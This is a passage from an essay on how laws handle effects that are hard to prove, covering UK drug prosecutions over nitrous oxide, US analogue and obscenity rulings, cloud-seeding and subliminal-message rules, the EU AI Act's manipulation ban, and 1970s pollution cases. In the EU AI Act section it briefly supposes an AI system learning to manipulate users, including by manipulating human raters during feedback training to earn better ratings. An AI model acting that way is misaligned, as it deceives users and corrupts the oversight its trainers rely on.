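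The offence of offering to supply a psychoactive substance avoids the scientific question almost entirely, because a person can be guilty even if they have nothing to sell or plan to hand over something else. It resembles the offence of offering illegal images that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Williams*. British prosecutors have seldom used the offer-to-supply offence, which accounted for about 2 per cent of prosecutions under the Act in England and Wales up to the end of 2017.

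### The nitrous oxide trials

The Act's most public failures came in August 2017, when two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* (2017) reports that in both cases prosecutors had charged people going to music festivals with possessing the gas with intent to supply it. The judge at Southwark Crown Court dismissed the case mid-trial after the prosecution's own expert said the Act's wording exempted the gas. The judge at Taunton also concluded that the gas was exempt.

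Other defendants had already been convicted of supplying the same gas, and Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* called the result a "legal lottery". When Lord Howarth asked in the House of Lords whether the government would review the Act, the Home Office minister replied that the two rulings did not bind other courts and that no formal review was planned (Hansard, *Wednesday 6th September 2017*, 2017).

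The trials collapsed over the Act's exemption for medicines, not for lack of a test, though critics took the collapses as proof that the Act was unworkable. Head of Legal's *Laughing gas and the Psychoactive Substances Act* (2017) pointed out that nobody disputed the gas's psychoactive effect. The Act borrows its definition of a medicinal product from medicines law, and part of that definition covers anything given to people to modify a physiological function by pharmacological means. This is close to the French definition that Michel Cantoni, the supermarket manager, had challenged in Strasbourg. Nitrous oxide modifies bodily functions, and dentists and midwives have long used it to relieve pain.

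The Court of Appeal settled the point in *R v Chapman & Ors* in November 2017. Four men convicted of possessing nitrous oxide with intent to supply it argued that they had committed no offence because the gas was a medicine. Police had found 408 canisters in Sonny Chapman's car and another 13,800 in his storage unit. The jury did not believe his claim that nearly all of them were for whipping cream in his catering business.

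The court relied on a European ruling about German shops that sold synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate the effects of cannabis. Under that ruling, a product is a medicine by function only if it benefits human health. The gas in canisters made for whipping cream and resold at festivals did not, so it fell outside the exemption. The same gas in a maternity ward would be a medicine, and courts have to decide each case on its facts. A barrister at 2 Hare Court chambers pointed out that a defendant could still argue that his particular canisters were meant to benefit health (2 Hare Court, 2017).

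The August prosecutions would have failed even with a better test of psychoactivity. Their failure still counts against a very broad definition, because a law that covers almost everything that affects the mind depends heavily on its exceptions. The ACMD had warned in 2015 that the bill would need "an impossible list of exemptions". This is a drafting problem, and *Chapman* largely resolved it for nitrous oxide without any new science.

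### Whether an indirect effect counts

On the eve of the *Chapman* hearing, the defence also tried to dispute that nitrous oxide was psychoactive at all. It produced a paper by David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology at Imperial College London. Nutt argued that the gas might produce some of its effects by relaxing blood vessels, and that nobody had proved a direct effect on the central nervous system. He wrote that proving one would require a brain-imaging study in which researchers gave volunteers the gas and measured whether it reduced the binding of a radioactive tracer to particular receptors.

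The Court of Appeal declined to admit the paper. The defendants had not disputed the point at trial, and one of them had obtained his own expert report, which agreed with the prosecution. The prosecution's expert, Philip Cowen of Oxford University, had relied on a study in humans, experiments on rodents and comparisons with drugs such as ketamine. Nutt criticised each of these but concluded only that nobody had proved the gas was psychoactive. The court also noted that the Act does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. It said that a controlled human study might satisfy a scientist but was "not a legal necessity" for proof in court.

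This directly answers the second premise of the measurability objection, since the court accepted several imperfect kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion. But the case was easy because nitrous oxide, unlike a newly made chemical, has a long history of human use. According to *Nitrous oxide*, a later report by the government's advisers, people have used the gas for its psychoactive effects for over 200 years and commonly report euphoria and uncontrollable laughter.

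In *Chapman*, the judges left the defence one opening by saying that the position might have been different if Nutt had offered a full alternative explanation of the gas's effects. Other defendants waited to see whether that would work. The defendant in the Court of Appeal case *Halpin* (2019), who was accused of selling the gas at festivals, had asked to delay his defence statement until the court decided *R v Rochester*. The *Rochester* judgment of 17 August 2018 held that nitrous oxide is capable of producing a psychoactive effect, and that ruling binds the lower courts.

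The same words are harder to apply to poppers. The ACMD called them psychoactive in August 2015, but in 2016 it advised that they fell outside the bill because they had no direct effect on the central nervous system. The government agreed. In November 2023 the Crown Prosecution Service still took this view in its guidance, which described poppers as the only known example. That view is difficult to reconcile with *Chapman*, where the court found no distinction in the Act between direct and indirect effects.

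More laboratory work could show exactly how poppers produce their brief rush, but not whether a drug that acts first on the blood vessels affects the mind "by stimulating or depressing" the central nervous system in the sense Parliament intended. Section 2 of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is vague on this point, and Parliament could clarify it by adding a few words. For nitrous oxide, the government eventually returned to listing substances by name, and in November 2023 it made the gas a controlled drug under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

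### What the prosecution figures show

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) counted 272 prosecutions, 183 convictions and 173 sentences in England, Wales and Scotland, nearly all of them by the end of 2017. In 2017 prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 cases under the 2016 Act and about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. But the 1971 Act covers the most popular illegal drugs and punishes simple possession. From December 2016 it also covered the latest synthetic cannabinoids, which had been among the most widely used new drugs.

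The figures show that convictions were possible, but it is less clear from them how often the evidence fell short. Of the offences that police in England and Wales recorded and finished investigating, 40 per cent led to a charge or summons. Another 42 per cent went no further because of difficulties with evidence or because a prosecution was not in the public interest. The review combined those two reasons, so it does not show how many cases failed because the police could not prove an effect. The Home Office found too little evidence to judge whether convictions were easy or difficult to obtain.

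The need for proof caused one clear delay, in Scotland. Scots law requires corroboration, meaning that evidence from more than one source must support the essential facts of a case. Officials had to prepare new packs of evidence to meet that rule, so Scottish prosecutions began only in May 2017, a year after the Act took effect.

The best evidence on the advisers' question comes from cases about synthetic cannabinoids. Several defendants argued that the receptor tests were not enough to show that these chemicals could have a psychoactive effect, and according to the Home Office, the Crown Courts ruled against them each time. Those rulings do not bind other courts, though. Synthetic cannabinoids also act on the same receptor as cannabis, and that receptor is one of the best-understood drug targets, so the tests would be harder to defend in a case about a compound with an unfamiliar mechanism.

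The Act also changed behaviour without any laboratory work. Shopkeepers selling small packets of unnamed powder did not need a receptor test to guess that customers took it for its effect on the mind. Within six months, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the new drugs and another 31 specialist shops that had closed. Some had stopped before the Act came into force. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had already closed when police came to deliver warning letters.

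The review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, a University of Glasgow thesis, Burgess (2021) argues that it failed to achieve most of them and that the Act's definition conflicts with the principle that criminal law should be as certain as possible. He faults the review for concentrating on open sales when the Act was also meant to stop hidden sales. The review acknowledged that street dealers had taken over much of the trade, that new substances kept appearing and that use in prisons remained high. These are serious shortcomings, but a better test would do little about most of them, since a dealer who sells synthetic cannabinoids in a park relies on not being caught and is unlikely to be counting on a gap in the forensic evidence.

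### Ireland's earlier law

Ireland's experience supports the measurability objection better than Britain's does. Its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010 also defines the substances it bans from sale by their effect on the mind, but it sets a higher threshold than the British Act. The substance must be able to cause hallucinations, dependence or a "significant" change in, for example, mood, perception or behaviour. An Irish prosecutor therefore has to prove both that the effect exists and how strong it is.

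By 2015 Irish prosecutors had obtained only a handful of convictions, and police complained that scientists could not supply the evidence they needed. Most of the shops had closed, however. Convictions may have been few partly because of those closures, and partly because Ireland had banned about 200 substances by name a few months before the Act, which gave prosecutors a simpler charge for many of the same products.

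Britain had two advantages. Its definition accepts any effect on mental functioning or emotional state, and its government paid for a central testing programme with ready-made expert statements. The comparison is rough, since the two countries differ in size and in how their police work, but it suggests that whether prosecutors can prove an effect depends partly on how large an effect the law requires and on who pays for the science.

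### The American test of similarity

The United States had tried to deal with altered drugs much earlier, through the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. May had this law in mind when she warned about the word "similar". As most courts read it, the Act treats a new substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most tightly controlled categories. It must also have a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than that drug's, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. This last alternative lets prosecutors rely on the seller's claims when pharmacological evidence is limited.

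The law is narrower than Britain's because it compares a substance with a known drug, so a mild stimulant that resembles nothing on the list stays legal. But the comparison also raises the question of how close the resemblance must be, which no experiment can answer.

A federal trial court in Colorado decided *United States v. Forbes* (1992) on that question. The government had charged the defendants over alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), a compound once sold as an antidepressant, claiming it was an analogue of two banned hallucinogens. Chemists disagreed about whether the structures were similar enough and had no agreed method for deciding. The court held the Act unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because the defendants could not have worked out in advance whether the law covered it.

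Most later courts have upheld the Act and treated *Forbes* as an exception, but the case still gives May's objection some support. It also shows that the more measurable part of a definition can be the vaguer one. Chemists can determine a molecule's structure very precisely, yet the defendants in *Forbes* could not be sure how the structural comparison would come out.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a defendant must know to be convicted of distributing an analogue. McFadden had supplied "bath salts", powders that imitate stimulants such as cocaine. The trial judge had told the jury, in effect, that he need only have intended people to consume them. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough and described two ways to prove knowledge. The government can show that the defendant knew federal law controlled the substance, even if he did not know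 which substance it was. Or it can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. Evidence that he hid his stock or lied to the police can help prove that he knew the substance was controlled.

If nobody has found out what a new powder does, American prosecutors cannot use the second route and must prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled. British law is stricter. Once prosecutors have proved that a substance is psychoactive, a court can convict a supplier who only suspected that it was, or who should have suspected it.

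## Laws passed although the effect was admitted to be unproven

In the British drug cases, prosecutors had to prove an effect because Parliament had made it an element of the offence, a fact required for conviction. More often, an effect is only the legislature's reason for passing a law. Lawmakers set speed limits because they believe fast driving kills people, but a prosecutor has to prove only the speed. If the belief were wrong, the limit would be pointless, but drivers and police would still know what it required. The measurability objection therefore does not apply to such a law. A critic has to argue that the government is restricting people for no good reason, which American courts usually leave to voters.

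A legislature also has an easier task than a jury. It decides once about a whole class of conduct and can act on a probability, while a jury has to decide about one product or defendant, often beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone who challenges the legislature's reason must also usually prove that no sensible lawmaker could have believed it.

### Magazines, films and "unprovable assumptions"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) concerned a Long Island shopkeeper who, in October 1965, twice sold a 16-year-old boy "girlie" magazines that were legal to sell to adults. New York made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors", and its legislature had declared such material "a basic factor in impairing the ethical and moral development of our youth".

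Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, thought it "very doubtful" that the legislature's belief was an accepted scientific fact. Commentators on the research agreed that nobody had demonstrated or disproved a causal link. That was enough for New York to win, because the Court asked only whether the belief was irrational. A law can fail even this lenient test. In 1923 the Court had struck down Nebraska's ban on teaching young children foreign languages, finding that knowledge of German could not reasonably be regarded as harmful.

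New York's statute used the word "harmful" but did not require prosecutors to prove harm. It defined the word by three features of the pictures, which had to appeal mainly to minors' "prurient, shameful or morbid interest", offend adult standards of what was suitable for minors, and have no redeeming social importance for them. Whether pictures met this test was a matter of opinion, but a judge could decide it by looking at the magazines, without knowing what became of the boy or predicting anyone's moral development.

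Five years later, in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to adults. Georgia officials had asked a court to stop two Atlanta cinemas from showing allegedly obscene films. The cinemas argued that the state could not regulate films for consenting adults without conclusive data that the films did harm. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger wrote that legislators and judges had always acted on "various unprovable assumptions", and gave antitrust law, securities regulation and the protection of parks as examples. He argued that a legislature may assume that obscene books corrupt character, just as people may assume that good books improve it.

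The comparison with good books is weak evidence that obscenity does harm, since an untested belief in one effect cannot confirm another. But Burger needed only to show that the Constitution does not require legislatures to prove their assumptions. He added that courts would not resolve doubts about a law's factual basis unless the law "plainly impinges upon rights protected by the Constitution itself", and the Court had long held that obscenity had no such protection.

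The Court also held that Georgia did not need expert witnesses to show that the films were obscene, because the judge could watch them. Watching them would not have been enough if the state had needed to prove that they made the audience more likely to commit crimes.

### Why California lost

California relied on a similar belief about violent video games, and arguably had more research behind it than New York had in 1968. American medical organisations had declared that well over 1,000 studies pointed overwhelmingly to a causal connection between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children, although fewer studies dealt with games. California's law prohibited selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18, and would not have required a prosecutor to prove that any game had harmed a child. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary when it took up *Brown v. Entertainment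 Merchants Association*, the law's three-part definition was closely modelled on New York's, with violence in place of nudity.

In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the state could not show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to minors. Most of the studies found only correlations, and the effects they reported were small, such as children making louder noises in the minutes after playing a violent game. One of the state's main researchers had accepted that cartoons produced effects of about the same size. Scalia held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough.

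These cases differ in the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demanded for the law. Under rational-basis review, which covers most economic and social legislation, a law survives if any reasonably conceivable set of facts would justify it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of serving it. The New York and Georgia laws were reviewed leniently because they dealt with obscenity. California asked for the same leniency for its law on violence sold to children, but the Court refused and held for the first time that the First Amendment protects video games, which moved the burden to the state (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

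Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have demanded too much of social science, and contrast its opinion with Justice Breyer's dissent, which accepted California's evidence. They have a point about long-term harm, because no researcher could ethically assign some children to years of violent games and compare their criminal records with those of other children. The proof the majority wanted may therefore be impossible to get. But if modest correlations were enough, a legislature could restrict many books and films on the same basis. Better studies might not have saved the law, because Scalia also objected that it singled out games while leaving other violent entertainment alone, and that it let any parent give a child a game the state considered dangerous.

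*Brown* was the Court's first free-speech decision to use the phrase "direct causal link", according to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*. A year later the Court struck down a federal law against lying about having won military medals, partly because the government had no evidence that such lies made the public value real medals less.

### Two rulings from 2025

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) gave legislatures wide freedom to act on uncertain science in *United States v. Skrmetti*. Tennessee had banned doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria (distress caused by a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity). The legislature found that the treatments carried serious risks, including infertility, and that it was likely "not all harmful effects" were yet known. The families who sued and the major American medical associations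 considered the treatments medically necessary for some adolescents.

In *Skrmetti*, the Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. It applied rational-basis review and held that the law responded directly to a continuing debate among medical experts. Quoting a 2007 case, it said that states have "wide discretion" where medicine and science are uncertain. It also cited an English review that had described the evidence on these treatments as "remarkably weak", to illustrate how open the questions were. The uncertainty thus helped to justify the law, which goes further than *Ginsberg*, where the Court held only that a lack of proof did not invalidate the law.

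The justices divided mainly over how strictly to scrutinize the law. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that it classified patients by sex, which would have required much stronger evidence from Tennessee. The majority held that it classified them only by age and by the medical use of the drugs. The ruling therefore does not establish that the treatments are harmful, and the result could have been different without any new medical research if the Court had viewed the classification differently.

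Nine days later, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court used a level of scrutiny between the two extremes. Texas requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and "harmful to minors". The definition again has three parts, none of which requires proof of harm. A site that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result. The law's sponsors had described online pornography as addictive and damaging to developing brains.

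The Court upheld the law by six votes to three without deciding whether those claims were true. Because only adults had a right to see this material, the Court treated the age check as an incidental burden on their protected speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas had to show that the law advanced an important interest and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted shielding children from sexual content as an important interest, relying on *Ginsberg* and a long history of similar laws. The trial judge, who applied strict scrutiny, had accepted that the interest was compelling but blocked the law because parents could use filtering software instead.

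*Paxton* offers little support for state restrictions on other material, since sexual content is the only kind the Court has treated as protected for adults but unprotected for children. For AI laws, the proof of harm required will depend largely on whether a court sees a rule as regulating a business or restricting speech. If xAI's free-speech claim against Colorado's 2024 act had succeeded, the state might have needed to prove harms that a legislature regulating ordinary products could assume.

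### When a jury has to find the corruption

England made a similar moral effect an element of a crime. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, an article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, is "such as to tend to deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. The phrase comes from an 1868 judgment, but the 1959 Act required courts to consider the whole work and its likely audience. The prosecution does not have to show that a book has corrupted anyone, but the jury must be sure that it would tend to corrupt its likely readers.

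Jurors usually read a book to decide whether it would deprave its readers. In the 1960 Old Bailey case against Penguin Books, the jury read D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* before hearing the defence witnesses. The judge explained that to deprave meant to make someone morally bad. Thirty-five witnesses, including critics, teachers and clergy, then testified for Penguin, and the jury acquitted. English juries give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the jurors thought the novel harmless or thought that its merit excused it.

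Section 4 of the Act allows that excuse for publications that serve the public good through their value to literature, art, science or learning. Experts may testify about that value, but courts have generally refused to hear them on whether a work tends to deprave and corrupt, reasoning that ordinary jurors can judge the effect on adults for themselves. In a drug case, by contrast, the prosecutor must call an expert to explain what a chemical does to the mind.

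In 1968 the Divisional Court made an exception and allowed expert evidence in a case about picture cards of violent battles, which a company sold to children with packets of bubble gum. The magistrates had refused to hear child psychiatrists, but the court held that they should have listened, because adults could not be expected to know how such cards affected children of different ages. In 1985 the Court of Appeal also allowed expert evidence in a case about a pamphlet on taking cocaine. The expert could explain what the drug did to people who took it in the ways described, and the jury decided whether the pamphlet tended to corrupt its readers. This division is sensible where part of the question is scientific, but there is still no agreed way to prove the moral part.

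In the appeal over Hubert Selby's novel *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, also in 1968, the publisher argued that the book's scenes of violence and degradation were so horrifying that they would turn readers against what they described. The same passage could therefore count as evidence of corruption or of the opposite. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the trial judge had not put this argument to the jury. It also said that a book must tend to corrupt a significant proportion of its likely readers, but gave no figure.

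### Readers who were already corrupt

*DPP v Whyte* (1972) concerned a couple who sold pornography from a bookshop in Southampton. The magistrates found that most of the likely customers were middle-aged and older men who already depended on such material. They acquitted the couple, reasoning that the books could not deprave men who were already depraved.

The House of Lords reversed the decision by three votes to two. Lord Wilberforce wrote that the Act also protected less innocent readers from further corruption, and addicts from feeding their addiction. The Lords also held that corruption could take place entirely in the mind, without affecting conduct. Under the magistrates' reasoning, a shop had become safer from prosecution as its customers became more devoted. The Lords' ruling ended that, but it also made the effect much harder to observe. Researchers could in principle look for a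 change in conduct, but they have almost no way to check for a continuing state of mind in an unidentified customer. Wilberforce doubted whether the Act would remain workable, and blamed its unscientific character for the position the magistrates had been in.

In 1979 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams recommended abandoning the "deprave and corrupt" test, which it found unsuitable for deciding what the law should prohibit. The committee reviewed claims that pornography increased sexual crime but did not find them proved. It started from the principle that the law should suppress conduct only if it harms someone. It proposed banning pictures and films if making them had involved physical harm to the participants or the sexual exploitation of children. It would have let shops sell other material that reasonable people found offensive, but only to adults and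 out of public view, and left written text unrestricted.

The proposed ban would have depended on how a film was made rather than on a prediction about its effect on viewers. Police can check whether an actor was injured or how old a child was, though not always easily. The committee's phrase "offensive to reasonable people" still calls for judgement, but people can judge offensiveness without predicting whether a film will corrupt its viewers.

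Parliament did not adopt the main proposals, and the 1959 test remains law. English courts have convicted many defendants under it without a reliable way to measure whether a work corrupts people, but the lack of one makes the verdicts hard to evaluate. Courts mostly excluded experts and juries gave no reasons, so a jury that found a book corrupting may only have found it disgusting, which is not the same in law. This supports the measurability objection more strongly than the British drug cases do, because in those cases scientists could at least explain and challenge the evidence for the effect.

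### Naming the purpose

Drafters can often avoid having to prove an unknown effect by making the law depend on a person's purpose. Under Tennessee's medical ban, for example, a doctor may give a minor puberty blockers for abnormally early puberty but not for gender dysphoria, and nobody has to establish whether the drug harmed the patient.

Weather modification is an older example. Since the late 1940s, companies have seeded clouds with dry ice or silver iodide to produce rain or suppress hail. It is hard to tell whether seeding works, because nobody knows how much rain would have fallen without it. In 2003, the U.S. National Research Council concluded that there was still no convincing scientific proof of its effectiveness. But researchers in Idaho later used radar to track snow forming along the path of a seeding aircraft.

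People who need to prove an effect can lose because of that uncertainty. In the 1960s, fruit growers in the Blue Ridge region paid for cloud seeding to protect their orchards from hail, and farmers in Pennsylvania blamed it for a drought. In 1968 a county court refused the farmers an injunction in *Pennsylvania Natural Weather Association v. Blue Ridge Weather Modification Association*. The court accepted that landowners had some right to the natural rainfall over their land, but the farmers could not prove that the seeding had taken any of it.

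Congress avoided this problem in a 1971 reporting law. The law defines weather modification as any activity performed "with the intention of producing artificial changes" in the atmosphere, and requires anyone who does it to report to the federal government. Because the test is intention, a company must report cloud seeding that has no effect, but a power station need not report steam that happens to alter the local weather. Enforcement is fairly simple because cloud seeders usually advertise what they are trying to do, and their customers pay them for it.

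Florida used the same approach in 2025 for a much harsher law. It is now a felony there to release a substance into the air "for the express purpose of affecting" the temperature, weather, climate or intensity of sunlight. Offenders face up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Prosecutors do not have to show that the weather changed. An airliner's exhaust can form clouds, but an airline that is only carrying passengers does not have the prohibited purpose.

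### Messages that may not work

Regulators took a similar approach to subliminal messages, which appear too briefly or faintly to notice. Public alarm began in 1957, when James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed that flashing hidden messages during films had increased a New Jersey cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim. In 1973, viewers complained about a toy advertisement that flashed the words "Get it". The U.S. Federal Communications Commission responded with a public notice in 1974, which declared that such broadcasts were contrary to the public interest because, "whether effective or not", they were intended to deceive.

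The notice describes a wrong that does not depend on the effect, because a broadcaster who tries to influence viewers without their knowledge treats them unfairly even if the attempt fails. The same reasoning underlies the criminal law of attempts and Britain's offence of offering to supply a psychoactive substance. This justification is weaker when the purpose is harmless in itself. Wanting rain is not obviously wrong, so a ban on trying to produce it still needs some reason to think that success would do harm.

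The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses purpose to regulate materials that have both peaceful and military uses. Its members may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a small sample of anthrax, but an army cannot stockpile it as a weapon. The rule also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, and applying it does not require knowing how many people a new strain could kill.

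### Hidden purposes and accidental harm

Purpose may also have to be proved, and people with bad purposes tend to hide them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. The convention has no inspection system to check what its members say about their laboratories. Large quantities can be good evidence of a weapons programme, since few peaceful projects need tonnes of anthrax, but a small research programme may look much the same whether it is defensive or offensive.

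Even in ordinary cases, it can be hard to infer intent from conduct that has a plausible innocent explanation. In 2000 a Republican television advertisement briefly flashed the word "RATS" as the word "bureaucrats" appeared. Its maker denied trying to send a subliminal message. The Federal Communications Commission asked stations about the advertisement and closed the matter without penalising anyone.

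A purpose test also misses accidental harm, such as floods caused by a company's machinery when nobody intended to change the weather. This gap matters especially for AI, because a system can develop behaviour that its makers did not plan.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act would have banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. The final wording of Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

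The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that a provider need not have intended the manipulation. They give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them. A system can also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, if manipulating the raters earns better ratings. A law based only on the provider's intent could miss both cases.

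Adding "or the effect" brings back the problem of proof that a purpose test avoids. An investigator has to compare what a user did with what the same user would have done without the technique, which cannot be observed. Under the guidelines, a plausible or reasonably likely causal link is enough, so the authorities do not need to trace every decision to its cause. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice could require stronger proof.

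Proof of a bad objective may not be enough either. The American notice condemned subliminal broadcasts even if they failed, but Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the technique cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Read literally, it does not cover a company whose attempt at manipulation fails. The requirement for harm is looser. The decision must be made in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, so an authority can act before anyone has been hurt.

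## Rules triggered by expected harm, and who must prove it

The EU's ban on manipulative AI uses the phrase "reasonably likely to cause", so it applies when people can reasonably expect an effect, without proof that the effect occurs. This is one of two ways to write a law that requires less knowledge. The other is to move the burden of proof onto the manufacturer. A legislature that uses either method can accept the third premise of the measurability objection, that no reliable test exists, and still try to make a rule work with a poor test.

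### What a poor test can prove

Suppose 5 per cent of products of a certain type are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous items but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe items. So only 40 of the 135 flagged items, or about 30 per cent, are dangerous. Of the 865 items that pass, 10, or about 1 per cent, are dangerous.

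The 30 per cent figure is low because the test wrongly flags a tenth of the safe products, and these outnumber all the dangerous ones. If half of the products were dangerous, a product that tested positive would have an 89 per cent chance of being dangerous. To interpret a positive result, a court therefore needs to know both the test's error rates and the share of products that are dangerous. With a new technology, nobody may know that share.

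A positive result in the original example is enough for some legal purposes but not for others:

| What the law requires | Is a positive result enough? |
|---|---|
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the item is dangerous | No |
| Clear and convincing evidence that it is dangerous | No |
| Proof that it is more likely dangerous than not | No, because 30 per cent is less than half |
| Proof that it may reasonably be expected to cause harm | Probably, if the harm is serious |
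| Reasonable suspicion that it is dangerous | Probably |

A second test could change some of these answers. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, an item that fails both has a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, which would satisfy the balance of probabilities. Repeating the first test might add much less, because whatever caused a safe item to fail once could cause it to fail again.

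Lowering the trigger also differs from lowering the standard of proof. A prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that a flagged item is dangerous, but could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, if researchers had firmly established the error rates and the share of dangerous items. By making the risk itself the offence, a legislature can keep the criminal standard of proof and still convict people on weaker evidence of danger. Of every 135 people caught this way, 95 would have had a safe item. That might be acceptable if the law only delayed a sale for further checks, but hardly if it sent the seller to prison.

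Moving the burden of proof to the seller may achieve less than it seems to, because the standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. If the seller only has to show that an item is more likely safe than not, even a flagged item meets the standard, since it has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If the seller has to show that the chance of danger is below one in a thousand, even an item that passed the test falls short, since about one in 90 such items is dangerous.

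### Fibres in Lake Superior

In pollution cases of the 1970s, American courts worked out how much evidence is needed to trigger a rule that depends on expected harm. An early one was *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. Reserve processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and every day flushed about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. Some of the fibres in the waste were practically identical to amosite, a form of asbestos that causes cancer in workers who inhale it. The federal government and three states sued, and after a 139-day trial the judge ordered Reserve to stop its discharges immediately, which meant closing the plant.

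Nearly every step from the waste to a case of cancer was uncertain. All the studies linking asbestos to disease in people concerned inhaled fibres, and nobody knew whether swallowing them did any harm. Arnold Brown, the main court-appointed expert, said that the fibre counts could show only that fibres were present, not how many. One scientist calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four, but he assumed twice the average concentration that the trial judge had found. Reserve's expert calculated that the water would need at least ten times the concentration his opponent had assumed, and that people would have to drink it for 60 years. Researchers found virtually no fibres from the plant in tissue from Duluth residents who had died.

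The federal water pollution law let the government act against pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The appeals court could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it held that "endangering" covered potential harm and that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to support the government's case. Brown's testimony illustrates this reasoning because he applied different standards of proof to the same evidence, depending on whether the decision was to publish a finding or to protect a town. As a scientist, he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician, he thought the fibres should not be in the drinking water.

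The court also matched the remedy to the evidence. It found no imminent danger, so it gave Reserve a reasonable time to switch to dumping its waste on land, but told it to reduce its air pollution sooner because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger. Closing the plant at once would have been costly, since it accounted for 12 per cent of US iron ore production, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*. Reserve eventually had until April 1980 to stop the dumping, as the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* records.

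Huch (2024) reports that later studies failed to establish that swallowing the fibres was a serious threat. By then, Reserve had been forced into an expensive change and had proposed spending about $243 million on a new disposal site and cleaner air. This does not make the decision wrong on the evidence available in 1975, because a government that acts whenever there is a 30 per cent chance of danger should expect to find no danger in most cases.

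### Lead in petrol

Two months before the Reserve decision, another federal appeals court demanded much firmer proof. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. A panel of judges overturned the order. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted proof that car exhausts added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

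Such proof was practically impossible to obtain. Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in high concentrations or that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead was in someone's blood, its source made no difference to its effect. Almost everyone breathed airborne lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses.

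In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright gave an example in which air pollution adds 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood and food adds another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. If the agency could regulate only sources that were dangerous by themselves, it could never regulate any of them, except possibly paint.

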